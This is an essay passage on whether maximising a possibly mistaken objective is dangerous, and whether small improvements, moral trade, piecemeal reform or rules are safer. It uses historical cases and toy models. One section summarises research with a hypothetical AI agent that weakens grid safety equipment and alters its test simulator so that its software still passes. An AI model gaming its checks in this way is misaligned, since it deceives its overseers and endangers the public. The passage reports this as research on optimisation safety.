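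Grunewald objects that it is circular to defend a theory about good outcomes by saying that believing it has good outcomes. But whether utilitarianism can be defended this way is a different question from whether it is dangerous. As a commenter on the essay replied, the historical record is still evidence against the claim that utilitarianism removes the constraints that keep people from doing harm. If it reliably did so, we would expect the first utilitarians to have defended some unusual cruelties, but on the whole they opposed cruelties that their contemporaries accepted.

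This reply is also limited, because the early utilitarians mostly argued for their views in a country where others could object and Parliament had to agree to any change. They used the theory to criticise laws and had little chance to reorganise society by it. The main exception is Mill's work for the East India Company, which ruled millions of people who had no vote and little means of objecting. Mill had more power there than Bentham ever had over anyone, and his admirers find this part of his record the hardest to defend. His case fits what the argument predicts, although one case can't establish a pattern.

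### Smallpox eradication

Single-minded pursuit of a goal has also produced some of the best results in history. When the World Health Organization began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing about two million. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost roughly $300 million.

The smallpox campaign originally planned to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the people in every affected country, but outbreaks continued in some places that had reached that figure. In late 1966, a team in Nigeria under the American doctor William Foege ran short of vaccine, so they searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one. The outbreak stopped although most of the population had never had the vaccine, and the campaign later adopted this method widely. Its leaders could drop the vaccination target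 because they could check it against a better measure, the number of people with smallpox.

That figure had other advantages as an objective. It could not fall below zero, so nobody had a reason to keep pushing once the disease was gone. The rash was easy to recognise, which made false reports easier to catch. Almost nothing that people value depends on the smallpox virus, and freedom from it helps with nearly any other aim. The organisation also had no army or police and needed each government's consent.

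The campaign had victims. The historian Paul Greenough has documented that vaccinators in South Asia in the 1970s broke into homes at night and held people down to vaccinate them. The goal was as good as any public goal can be, but it still led some of the people pursuing it to treat refusal as an obstacle. There was far less coercion than in China in 1983, perhaps partly because the campaign was short and used small teams.

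Smallpox is also a favourable example for confident plans. In 1955 the same organisation launched a campaign to eradicate malaria, largely by spraying DDT. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, recorded cases fell to 17 in 1963. The authorities cut back the spraying, and by the end of the decade an epidemic had infected more than half a million people. The organisation gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969. The campaign still saved a great many lives, and it failed more because mosquitoes became resistant and budgets shrank than because anyone was mistaken about what is good.

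### Selection bias and the harm of doing nothing

Anyone can reach either conclusion by choosing the right examples. Historians write more about disasters than about programmes that worked tolerably well, and disasters with one clear goal make better stories than those with several. Suppose 500 large programmes have a single goal, 500 have several, and 2 per cent of each kind end in disaster, which makes ten disasters of each kind. If historians write about nine of the single-goal disasters and three of the others, three-quarters of the case studies will feature a single goal, even though it made no difference to the risk.

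A fair test would list ambitious programmes by what their founders said at the start, then compare how they turned out. Nobody appears to have done this. It would be difficult, because planners rarely write down a utility function, and a failed plan looks more fanatical in hindsight than a successful one. If the campaign against smallpox had collapsed in 1975, critics could have called it the obsession of a few confident doctors.

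The choice of cases also hides the harm people do by leaving things as they are. The fanaticism essay acknowledges that if its table included every death, it would consist mostly of disease, accidents, starvation and old age. Most of those deaths didn't result from anyone's plan, so they don't appear in lists of dangerous ideas, but some were preventable. If governments had delayed the smallpox campaign for ten years out of caution, and people had kept dying at the 1967 rate, the delay would have killed about 20 million people, more than the lowest estimate for the Chinese famine.

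People can also do this kind of harm on principle. In the summer of 1847, during the Irish famine, the British government's soup kitchens were feeding about three million people a day. The government closed them that autumn, although the famine was not over, because ministers believed that Irish landowners should pay for the Irish poor. About a million people died over the whole famine. The ministers were not trying to maximise happiness, and if they had aimed only to save as many lives as possible, they would have kept the kitchens open.

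## The reply that small improvements are safe

If doing nothing can also kill people, a critic of maximising has to offer some other way to act. A popular suggestion is to improve the world in small steps. On this view, when the utility function is wrong, total optimisation is dangerous but marginal optimisation is safe, or at least much safer.

The reply makes two claims. The first is that someone considering a small change only has to know whether it makes things better, while a total optimiser needs a correct ranking of every outcome within its reach, because it picks one from among them all. The second is that a small change leaves in place whatever other people already protect, including things the person making the change has never thought about.

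### Only the direction has to be right

Even an agent that ignores y raises true value by about 0.10 if it starts with 10 units of x and 90 of y, moves one unit from y to x, and then stops.

People with very different ideals can agree on this step. Suppose four people judge divisions by w√x + √y, where w is the weight each gives to x, and the correct weight is 1.

| Weight on x | Ideal amount of x | True value of that ideal |
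|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 13.42 |
| 1 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 3 | 90 | 12.65 |
| y doesn't count | 100 | 10.00 |

All four people support moving the first ten units, which raises true value from 12.65 to 13.42. They disagree only about what to do after that. If each could impose their own ideal, the third person would leave true value at 12.65 and the fourth would lower it below that.

In general, a small change alters true value by about v₁Δ₁ + v₂Δ₂ + …, where each Δ is the change in one good and each v is what another unit of that good is currently worth. To judge a small change, the agent only needs to know whether this sum is positive. A total optimiser also has to know how each v will change as it goes. A unit of y is worth about 0.05 when there are 90 units, but the last unit is worth 1. The agent can learn the first figure from the world around it, but it has no experience of a world with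 one unit of y left.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell applies the same reasoning to moral argument in *Marginal Persuasion* (2025). He argues that people can reject extreme forms of impartial altruism and still agree that most of us should be somewhat more impartial and pay more attention to cost-effectiveness. He thinks critics of effective altruism should say whether they accept this. As an exception, he allows that it may occasionally be worth making things worse for a while to reach something much better.

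### Most of the good

Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, gives a related argument for holding back in *Reflecting on the Last Year* (2023), the opening talk at a conference of effective altruists a few months after FTX collapsed. He explained it at greater length in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good.

Ord imagines a choice between saving 1 life, 99 lives and 100 lives. A strict maximiser says that only saving 100 is right. Ord thinks the important difference is between saving 1 and saving 99 or 100. He prefers scalar consequentialism, on which acts are better or worse in proportion to the good they do and the best act has no special status. This view doesn't imply that saving the hundredth person is dangerous, and saving 100 is still the best choice if nothing else is at stake.

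The danger comes from the other effects of real options. Ord's example is a woman who takes up running and becomes fitter and happier as her times improve. If she cares only about her times, she will eventually sacrifice her career and relationships for a slightly faster one. The summary of the interview *Toby Ord on the perils of maximising the good that you do* describes a swimmer who goes from 80 to 100 per cent effort and, to save the last few seconds, gives up hobbies, risks injury and perhaps takes steroids. Ord sees the same pattern in hospital waiting-time targets, which help at first but eventually lead staff to rush patients through at the expense of their care.

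Ord explains that people use up the best opportunities first. The options that remain add little to the main goal, and some of them wreck everything else. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that effective altruists should aim to do "most of the good that you can" rather than the most good. Ord liked the idea but thought the slogan needed work.

The two-good example fits this pattern. The first ten units that the agent moves add 1.31 to true value through x and remove 0.54 through y, while the last ten add 0.51 and remove 3.16. An agent that stops at 80 per cent of the highest possible score finishes with a true value of 13.42, well above where it began. But one that stops at 90 per cent ends with the same true value it started with. How early the agent needs to stop therefore depends on y, which its score leaves out.

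Aiming for most of the good is also much more ambitious than taking a small step, since reaching 80 per cent means moving 70 units. This aim protects people only if the harmful options come last. Wiblin says they do, because people are most reluctant to take them. That is true of a runner who still cares about her friends, but someone with only one goal feels no such reluctance and will take a harmful option early if it adds a lot to the score.

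### Trading with people who disagree

Someone who is certain that only happiness matters may see no reason to stop at 80 per cent. Ord answers that such a person still lives among people who value other things, and can often get more happiness by making deals with them.

Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering, and her friend Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Neither would adopt the other's cause for its own sake, but they agree that Paul will give up meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Both make a small sacrifice and think the trade makes the world better.

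People with opposed views can also trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. The two gifts roughly cancel out, so both would prefer that the full $2,000 go to Oxfam. The deal works even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as well. Each then sees the two gifts as worth a single $500 gift to their own side, so Oxfam is the better choice if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their side.

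The last steps towards a maximum are especially suitable for trade. When the agent in the two-good example moves its last ten units, it gains 0.51 through x, and the people who value y lose 3.16. They could offer the agent something it values at more than 0.51 to leave those units alone, and both sides would be better off. An agent that refuses to consider such offers may do worse even by its own objective.

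The main obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't eating meat in secret and wasn't about to become a vegetarian anyway. Ord points out that this is a particular problem for consequentialists, because under most forms of consequentialism, an agent should break a deal if nobody can enforce it and no reputation is at stake. People who refuse on principle to break promises are safer to deal with. A maximiser who wants the benefits of moral trade therefore has a reason to become someone who keeps promises without recalculating each time.

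Some people have tried to organise moral trade on a larger scale. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites matched Ralph Nader supporters in closely contested states with Al Gore supporters in safe ones so they could swap votes. In 2012, another site planned to pair donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before any trades took place.

Moral trade protects only those who have something to offer or someone to bargain for them. Farm animals gained from the deal between Victoria and Paul because Victoria cared about them. An agent powerful enough to take whatever it wants also has little reason to trade.

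### What one more donation does

People use marginal reasoning most often when they give to charity. A donor has to know what her own donation would add to what others already give, not how an ideal world would divide its money among medicine, schools and courts.

The effect of an extra donation can differ a lot from a charity's average results. Suppose one charity has spent £10 million and saved 5,000 lives, at £2,000 each. It has already worked in the places that are easy to reach, so its next £1 million would save only 100 lives. Another charity has spent an average of £4,000 per life, but its next £1 million would save 200. The donor should choose the second charity, even though it has spent more per life so far.

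The gains from such choices can be large without being extreme. Ord told 80,000 Hours that people in rich countries have about 100 times as much money as the people they could help most, so it isn't surprising that the same amount of money does about 100 times as much good for those people. He also noted that someone who gives 10 per cent of their income instead of 1 per cent, and chooses a charity ten times as effective, does 100 times as much good. That person keeps 90 per cent of their income and doesn't have to lie or break the law.

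A donor can also support only one cause without leaving the others unfunded. If she gives all her money to prevent malaria, museums and courts stay open because other people pay for them. In the two-good example, someone who controls one unit out of 100 can safely put it into x, even if she thinks y is worthless, but a ruler who controls all 100 units can't safely put them all into x. Whether the donor's choice is safe therefore depends on how much she controls and how many others make the same choice.

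She also has to consider how others will respond. Rebecca and Christopher each reasoned correctly about what $1,000 would add if the other's plans stayed fixed, but together they were about to spend $2,000 for almost no effect.

### Piecemeal reform

The philosopher Karl Popper applied the reply to politics in a 1940 lecture, which the software blogger leontrolski (2022) reprinted in *Karl Popper on rewrites*. Popper was then teaching in New Zealand and regarded his political writing as his "war effort" against totalitarianism (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*).

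Popper contrasts two kinds of reformer. The "Utopian engineer" draws up a blueprint of the ideal society before doing anything else. The "piecemeal engineer" looks for the worst existing evils and reforms one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the schools. Popper thinks people can agree about evils much more easily than about ideals, because those who suffer can judge their own situation but hardly anyone can judge a plan for a whole society. If a small reform goes wrong, it does limited damage and the reformer can correct it.

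Small reforms also make it easier to learn what each change does, because a government that changes everything at once can't tell which change caused which result. Popper adds that people become attached to a blueprint once they have made great sacrifices for it. They may also change their minds about the ideal before they reach it, and find that they have been moving in the wrong direction.

His argument about complaints helps explain why planners miss their mistakes. Rebuilding a society disrupts many people's lives for years, so the planner has to ignore a lot of complaints to get anything done, and he ends up ignoring the reasonable ones too. On this account, the size of a plan may make a planner stop listening, even if he began with some doubts about it.

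The smallpox campaign followed Popper's recommendation by adopting Foege's method after it had worked in a single outbreak. China's leaders tried a two-child limit in one county only after they had imposed a one-child limit on the whole country.

Popper was mainly concerned with mistakes about facts, which small steps expose more reliably than a mistaken objective. If an agent counts only x, its score won't reflect a loss of y, so the warning has to come from people who value y. After a small step, they still have most of their y and can object as usual, so they have a good chance of stopping the next step.

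Popper's method allows ambitious aims. He thought creating institutions to prevent war was not very difficult. He also accepted that an engineer can design a whole factory in advance, once many earlier improvements have supplied the necessary experience.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that most officials already work in small steps. *The science of "muddling" through* (Lindblom, 1959) describes an official responsible for policy on inflation. The official could list every relevant value, decide how much of one is worth how much of another, and compare every possible policy, from abolishing markets to abolishing public controls. Or he could aim mainly to keep prices level, consider a few other goals such as full employment, and ignore the rest. According to Lindblom, the first method is practical only for very simple problems.

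He called the second method "successive limited comparisons". The official compares a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one, picks one, and later does the same again. The University of Utah course page *Muddling Through* explains that officials using this method work out their values while they compare policies, not beforehand. An official might have to decide whether 20,000 more jobs would justify slightly higher inflation next year, but he never has to decide what employment is worth in general.

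This official has deliberately left most values out of his objective, and we would expect this to be dangerous. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, Lindblom replied that every important value has a "watchdog". If the official neglects small savers, someone who represents them will object, and the resulting bargaining may take account of more values than any single planner could.

Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, concludes that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has held up well. The claim about watchdogs needs separate support, because it could be false even if comprehensive planning is impossible. For example, the peasants in Prussia and Saxony who lost their grazing and firewood had no effective watchdog in the forestry office.

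### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues give mathematical support to both parts of the reply, with one result about why total optimisation goes wrong and another about why limited optimisation can help. They consider an agent with a fixed objective that scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

Marklund and colleagues measure the agent's results against two baselines. One is the value of the world if the agent acts in complete ignorance. A robot with an untrained control system will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does no great harm. The other is the value of the world if a very capable agent pursues an objective unrelated to the true one. Such an agent would rearrange everything to suit its goal, and almost nothing of value would survive. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between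 the two baselines.

In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and a fraction p of all outcomes are safe. The agent can bring about only a fraction a of them, and the designer doesn't know in advance which ones. For the agent to reach a safe outcome with probability q (where q is greater than p), its objective must contain at least this many bits of information about the true objective:

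(1/a) × [q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The part in square brackets is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/a appears because the agent goes down its ranking until it finds an outcome it can bring about. If it can bring about only one outcome in a billion, it will typically pass over about a billion before finding one. The objective therefore has to be right about a very long list of outcomes.

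Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, the agent can bring about one in a billion, and the designer wants a 90 per cent chance of safety. The part in brackets is then 17.5 bits, and the total is 17.5 billion bits, or about two gigabytes. A person who says which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 17.5 billion answers. The largest set in Aouad and colleagues' experiments had 300,000 comparisons.

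The paper's practical example is an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts part of the grid down, so the agent makes the equipment less sensitive. It then alters the simulator so that its software still passes the tests. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could forbid these two tricks once they knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

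The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one gives no information about any other. This is a very strong assumption, because people who know that one massacre is terrible can infer that most others are too, and a short rule can cover an enormous number of outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, but the groups are still independent of one another. The factor 1/a then depends on how easily the agent can reach a group. They argue that the factor could stay just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That is doubtful for broad groups, because an agent might almost always be able to reach some outcome in which everyone stays alive, even if it could rarely reach any particular one. The factor for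 that group would be close to 1, and the required information could be far smaller. The paper leaves other kinds of generalisation to future work, so the theorem doesn't establish that real objectives need an impossible amount of information.

### Why a little optimisation can help

The other result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, concerns an agent that starts with harmless behaviour and pays a penalty for departing from it. A number λ sets how much the agent cares about its score compared with the penalty. The probability that it chooses a given plan is then proportional to

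(starting probability of the plan) × e^(λ × score)

Suppose the agent has three plans. The good one has a true value of 1, the useless one has a true value of 0, and the agent's objective scores both correctly. The third is a disaster with a true value of −100, but the objective gives it a score of 10. At first, the agent chooses each of the first two plans about half the time and the disaster one time in a million.

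| λ | Chance of good plan | Chance of disaster | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.01% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 72% | 1.2% | −0.45 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 99.1% | −99.1 |

A little optimisation helps because it mostly moves the agent from the useless plan to the good one. With more optimisation, the huge score of the disastrous plan outweighs its tiny starting probability. At λ = 1 the agent is more likely than before to choose the good plan, but the expected result is already worse than doing nothing new.

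The first small step of optimisation helps whenever higher-scoring plans tend to be truly better among the plans the agent already uses, weighted by how often it uses them. Marklund and colleagues' proof uses an objective made of a faint copy of the true one plus random noise, which is enough, on average, to make the first step an improvement. They conclude that if some of the agent's starting plans are better than others, then however little information the designer can supply, some objective with that much information and some λ above zero will beat the harmless starting behaviour.

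This is a precise version of the claim that a small step only has to be in the right direction. But the theorem shows only that a suitable objective and limit exist. It doesn't show that a particular objective will help, how large λ can safely be, or whether the gain will be big enough to matter. In the example, a λ of 0.5 is safe but a λ of 1 isn't. To choose between them, the designer would have to know about the disastrous plan, and could then simply correct that plan's score.

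## Where small improvements go wrong

A small step is fairly safe if an agent takes it once, alone and in the right direction. But agents usually take many steps, others take similar ones at the same time, and some changes can't be divided into small pieces.

### No stopping point

If the agent that counts only x moves one unit at a time, its first forty steps raise true value to its peak at x = 50. The next step lowers true value by only 0.0007, but by x = 80 each step lowers it by about 0.06. The agent's score still rises by 1 with every step, so it continues. After 90 steps, it reaches the same point that a total optimiser would have reached at once.

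People who value y might stop the agent, but gradual losses are hard to notice. Suppose a critic can't detect a loss smaller than 0.1. If she compares each state with the one just before it, she first objects when x goes from 89 to 90, and by then the whole gain is gone. If she compares each state with the best one so far, she objects at x = 62, when true value is still 14.04.

A defender of small steps can answer that marginal reasoning has its own stopping rule. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi describes the rule that effective altruists' reasoning implies. Donors fund the most effective work until extra money there does no more good than it would in the next most effective work, and then start funding that too. In the two-good example, this rule stops the agent at x = 50, where another unit is worth the same whichever good it goes to.

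But the rule can only compare goods that the agent counts, so an agent that ignores y keeps going unless other people's protests or a review of its objective stop it.

### Small steps that add up

Suppose ninety people each control one of the 90 units of y. Each correctly calculates that moving their unit to x would raise true value by 0.10 if nobody else moved theirs. If they all move their units at once, they expect a total gain of about 9, but true value falls by 2.65.

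The philosopher Amia Srinivasan sees this assumption in effective altruism. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a review of a book by MacAskill, she writes that the movement's calculations "presuppose that everyone else will continue to conduct business as usual". Broi quotes a reply by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who says that he is neither a community nor a state and can determine only what he will do. That is true, but what he should do depends on what other people will do.

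If the ninety people act in turn and each checks the current state first, only the first forty will move a unit. If they have to act at the same time, they need to talk beforehand. Broi points out that someone who wants to do the most good already has a reason to contact the others, since that is one of the available acts.

Discussion doesn't help when everyone overlooks the same thing. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) describes a mild case. Charity evaluators prefer programmes with strong evidence, and almost all of these improve health or income. One donor who plays safe in this way does no harm, but if every donor does so year after year, justice and liberty get very little money, even though nobody decided they matter less.

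A government can cause the same problem by itself, because one decision applies to everyone. A 2 per cent rise in grain quotas may seem minor to a ministry, but it could take the last reserves of every poor county.

### Steps in the wrong direction

Small steps protect an agent from going too far, but not from going the wrong way. If the sign of the objective is reversed, moving even the first unit from x to y lowers true value by 0.11.

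The same happens when the agent's utility function leaves out a group that the agent harms. Suppose a meal of pork benefits the person who eats it by 1 and harms the pig by 3. A policy that makes pork slightly cheaper then does a net harm of 2 for every extra meal, starting with the first. Popper expected complaints to reveal such mistakes, but pigs can't complain about the policy.

An agent doesn't have to be very sure of its direction to take a small step. At x = 10, moving one unit gains 0.101 in the right direction and loses 0.110 in the wrong one, so the agent needs to be only about 52 per cent confident. Moving ten units gains 0.77 or loses 2.65, so the agent needs to be about 78 per cent confident.

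An agent with no idea which way to go should stay where it is. The economist Richard Lipsey shows in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (2017) that when value rises to a peak and falls away ever more steeply on either side, a wrong step loses more than a right step of the same size gains, so a blind guess has a negative expected value. He doesn't conclude that governments should do nothing, because they usually have some idea which way to go.

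This answer helps only agents that doubt they are heading in the right direction. Someone who is 99 per cent confident that pigs don't matter passes the test easily, whatever the size of the step.

### Fixing one fault at a time

Popper advised reformers to find the worst evils and deal with them one by one. The general theory of the second best, a theorem Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956, shows that this approach can do harm even when the reformer is right about every fault. If one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others may make things worse.

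Suppose a factory is the only maker of a dye. Making each tin costs £4 and does £6 of damage to a river. Buyers would take 20 tins a day if the dye were free, and they take one fewer for each £1 added to the price. The factory makes the most profit by charging £12 a tin. This economy has two faults, which are that the factory has no competitors and that it doesn't pay for the damage. The net value in the table is what the tins are worth to buyers, minus the cost of making them and the damage to the river.

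| What the government does | Price | Tins sold per day | Net value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £12 | 8 | £48 |
| Ends the monopoly | £4 | 16 | £32 |
| Taxes the damage at £6 a tin | £15 | 5 | £37.50 |
| Does both | £10 | 10 | £50 |

Either reform alone makes things worse, but both together make things better. The monopolist's high price was already limiting the pollution. Ending the monopoly removes that limit, while the tax alone pushes sales even further below the ideal of ten tins.

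*Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) gives a real example. Advisers sometimes tell a developing country to abolish its sugar subsidies because subsidies distort the market. But if American producers are still subsidised, their sugar can wipe out the local industry and leave its workers unemployed.

Even a cautious rule, such as cutting the highest tariff first, can fail. If people use the imported good together with a domestic one that they already buy too much of, making the import cheaper leads them to buy even more of the domestic one.

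These examples count against reform by formula more than against small steps. Suppose a regulator lowers the price of dye by £1 at a time and measures the net value after each cut. The value rises from £48 to £49.50 and then to £50, but falls to £49.50 when the price reaches £9. She returns to £10 and does as well as both reforms together. But she must include the river in her measurements. If she counts only the buyers and the factory, the value she measures keeps rising until the price reaches £4.

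Lipsey recommends something similar. He thinks there are no general rules for piecemeal improvement, but that economists can give useful advice when the goal is narrow and the results are measurable, such as cutting a pollutant by a given amount at the lowest cost. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, published in *Cato Journal*, is harsher, arguing that the theory belongs to a blackboard model and can't advance the analysis of public issues. That may be a fair criticism of the equations, but real reforms can interact too, as the sugar case shows.

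Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, applies the worry to justice in general. He calls narrowly targeted reform "problem solving" and argues that separate solutions may interact in ways that set back justice in the long run. But he doesn't think reformers should aim at an ideal society instead, because the same interactions make it impossible to know how to get there.

### Benefits and losses that come in lumps

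Côté and Steuwer use "myopic marginalism" to mean predicting what the next donation will do from what the last one did. This works for bed nets, since one more net does about as much good as the one before. It fails when nothing happens until enough people contribute. In their example, a farmer needs two people to lift a rock. The first person can't move it alone, so a farmer who judged the second person by the first would never hire anyone.

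Harmful customs can work like this. In China, families bound their daughters' feet partly because men would not marry women with unbound feet, so a family that stopped on its own ruined its daughter's chances of marrying. The custom lasted a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up.

Suppose a village has 100 families, and a family that gives up such a custom alone loses 5 units of utility. Once 30 families have stopped, the rest follow, and every family ends up 10 units better off than at the start. A campaign that has persuaded 29 families has done 145 units of harm, but persuading one more brings the total to a gain of 1,000. An evaluator who visited after 20 families had stopped would report that the campaign was hurting people and advise donors to stop funding it.

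If the evaluator knew that the threshold was 30, she could judge the whole campaign instead of the latest family. Côté and Steuwer mention the Shapley value, which credits each participant with their average contribution over all the orders in which people could have joined. Each person who lifts the rock then gets half the credit. But nobody knows the threshold for a custom in advance. People practised footbinding only in China, so campaigners there had no earlier cases to learn from.

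Broi's discussion suggests that uncertainty about the threshold can smooth out the expected benefit. A donor to an election campaign can't know whether a gift will decide the result, but can estimate how much it changes the chance of winning. Similarly, if the village's threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, persuading the first family has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 5, or about 5. The village campaign is therefore worth supporting, even though persuading the first family will almost certainly result in a loss.

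But this probability is invented. Côté and Steuwer doubt that anyone can estimate such thresholds reliably, and conclude that donors may reasonably support either bed nets or campaigns against oppressive customs. They still think effective altruists are right to advise against giving to wealthy universities.

Overlooking a lumpy loss is more dangerous than overlooking a lumpy benefit, which only means missing a chance to do good. Suppose a stock of 1,000 fish recovers every year as long as at least 200 remain, and each boat catches 50 a year. Sixteen boats do no lasting harm, but a seventeenth leaves 150 fish and the stock dies out. Nothing that happens with the first sixteen boats warns of this, and nobody can undo the loss afterwards. Someone who doesn't know where the threshold is can't be sure how far short of it to stop.

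### Better states beyond a worse one

Small improvements can also lead to a state that no further small change improves, even though a much better state exists. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus compares societies to points in a landscape, with more just societies higher up. If the landscape has a single peak, like Mount Fuji, a climber who always goes uphill will reach the top. If it has several peaks, the climber may get stuck on a low one.

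Scott Page gives an example in Cosmos + Taxis' *Symposium on Gerald Gaus's The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2018). A society runs each of ten areas of life by a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which allows 59,049 arrangements. The best one scores 100 for justice. One alternative differs from it in two areas and scores 80, while another differs in eight areas and scores 90. A society that must choose between the alternatives can have more justice now or be closer to the ideal, but not both. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice" and argues in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems* (2018) that societies are almost certain to face it if the justice of each institution depends on the others.

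Reformers can escape a low peak by changing several things at once, as the government did when it ended the dye monopoly and taxed the damage. But they have to find the right combination, and with twenty areas of life there are 190 pairs and 4,845 sets of four. Page adds that the more peaks there are, the further reformers need to look, and the harder it is to predict what they will find.

Philosophers disagree about whether reformers need to know where the highest peak is. Amartya Sen argued that they don't, since we can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing about the highest one. John Simmons replied that reformers who ignore the highest peak may wander or get stuck. According to David Wiens's account in the same symposium, Gaus thought that Simmons could be right only if the landscape is moderately rugged. If there is a single peak, reformers can reach it just by climbing.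 If the landscape is extremely rugged, even neighbouring societies differ greatly in justice, so a small step can also lead to a much less just society.

Gaus himself was wary of giving up a fairly certain local improvement to pursue an uncertain ideal. Suppose a society that scores 80 can either move to 90 for certain or try for 100 by a route that passes through 60, where it will stay if the attempt fails. The attempt has the higher expected score only if its chance of success is above 75 per cent. Few people who have planned an unfamiliar society have had good evidence that their chance of success was that high.

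Srinivasan's larger complaint is that thinking at the margin does nothing about the deep sources of misery, such as debt, war and the exploitation of labour. She accepts that effective altruism could in principle support an anti-capitalist revolution if that would do the most good, but asks how anyone would put a value and a probability on a society so different from this one. In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, Crary (2026) makes the related criticism that effective altruism relies on the assumptions of standard neoclassical economics.

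Broi makes the complaint more precise. Effective altruists often assume that each extra pound spent on a problem does less good than the last, so they take the easiest gains first. Suppose two donors can each fund ordinary aid or a campaign for systemic change. If both fund aid, they do 1 unit of good. If one switches to the campaign, the total falls to 0.6, because the campaign needs both of them. If both switch, it rises to 2. When both are funding aid, then, neither can do more good by switching alone.

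Taking the easy gains may also make the larger change harder to achieve. A charity that provides a good service may attract people who would otherwise have pressed the government to provide one. Broi claims only that effective altruists might overlook a campaign with these features, not that any real campaign has them.

These are good reasons to think that small steps can miss large improvements, but not that a large change would be safe if the utility function is wrong. A donation to a revolution may be a small step for the donor, but a successful revolution changes the whole society, including any goods the revolutionaries failed to count.

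### When small steps are safe

The marginal reply is most convincing when an agent can reverse its steps, gets independent feedback, controls only a small share of the total, and moves in a direction that many moral views accept.

Being able to reverse a step can make it worth taking. The earlier act, with a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 20, had an expected value of −1.1. If the agent notices the harm in time to stop after a tenth of it, the possible loss is only 2 and the expected value rises to 0.7.

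That requires feedback from people or measurements that don't depend on its objective. *Social Experimentation in an Unjust World* (Barrett and Buchanan, 2023) argues that social experiments can reduce uncertainty about which goals are worth pursuing and how to achieve them. It also warns that an experiment may not produce relevant information, that people may never run the most informative experiments, and that the results may go unused. For example, China's leaders allowed a two-child limit in Yicheng in the 1980s but kept the one-child policy for about thirty more years.

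Whether an agent's share is small depends on how much is left of what it uses up. One unit is a ninetieth of y when x is 10, but a fifth when x is 95. Moving that unit then loses 0.18, more than the first step gained. The agent also has to add the shares of everyone else likely to take the same step.

An agent can use agreement between moral views to decide when to stop. The four people who gave x different weights all supported moving the first ten units. Three would have continued to x = 50, and only two would have gone further. A rule that required three votes out of four would therefore have stopped at the best division. This works only if somebody in the group cares about whatever the step would harm. Romans, for example, might have agreed more readily on a slightly more efficient slave market than on a small step towards abolition.

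## Rules, limits and choosing less than the best

An agent often can't tell beforehand whether it could undo a step or whether anyone would notice the harm. It could also protect itself by not letting its own calculation settle every choice, as utilitarians have recommended since the nineteenth century.

### Why utilitarians follow rules

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill considered the complaint that nobody has time to work out how an act will affect everyone's happiness. He replied that people have had all of human history to learn which kinds of act do harm. Sailors carry an almanac with the positions of the stars already calculated, so they don't have to work them out at sea. Mill thought people could likewise rely on "secondary principles", such as the bans on murder and theft, and appeal directly to the greatest happiness only when those principles conflict.

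R. M. Hare developed this into a two-level theory in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles that their upbringing has made second nature. At the critical level, they choose those principles by their consequences. Hare placed real people somewhere between two imaginary extremes, an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias who could think critically all the time, and a "prole" who could never do so.

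Smart used the term "rule worship" for keeping a rule when you know that breaking it would do more good. For him, rules mainly save time. In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), his opponent Bernard Williams compares such rules to the way a company handles gas bills. Checking every bill costs more than the occasional mistake, so the company sends them all unchecked. But once a clerk has stopped a bill and found the error, the company gains nothing by sending it anyway.

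The comparison fails if the clerk is bad at spotting errors. Suppose a man is convinced on 100 occasions that a lie would do good. He is right 70 times, gaining 1 each time, and wrong 30 times, losing 5 each time. If he tells all 100 lies, the total is 70 − 150 = −80. He would do better never to lie, even though he is usually right, because he can't tell which 30 cases are the mistakes.

### The charge that utilitarianism is easy to abuse

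Critics say that anyone can excuse a crime by claiming that it serves the greater good. Modern utilitarians reply that their theory gives them reason to distrust all such claims, including their own, because most claims that an atrocity would make the world better have turned out to be false. They add that people can misuse a true theory, and that critics who say utilitarianism justifies atrocities may persuade some of its followers to commit them.

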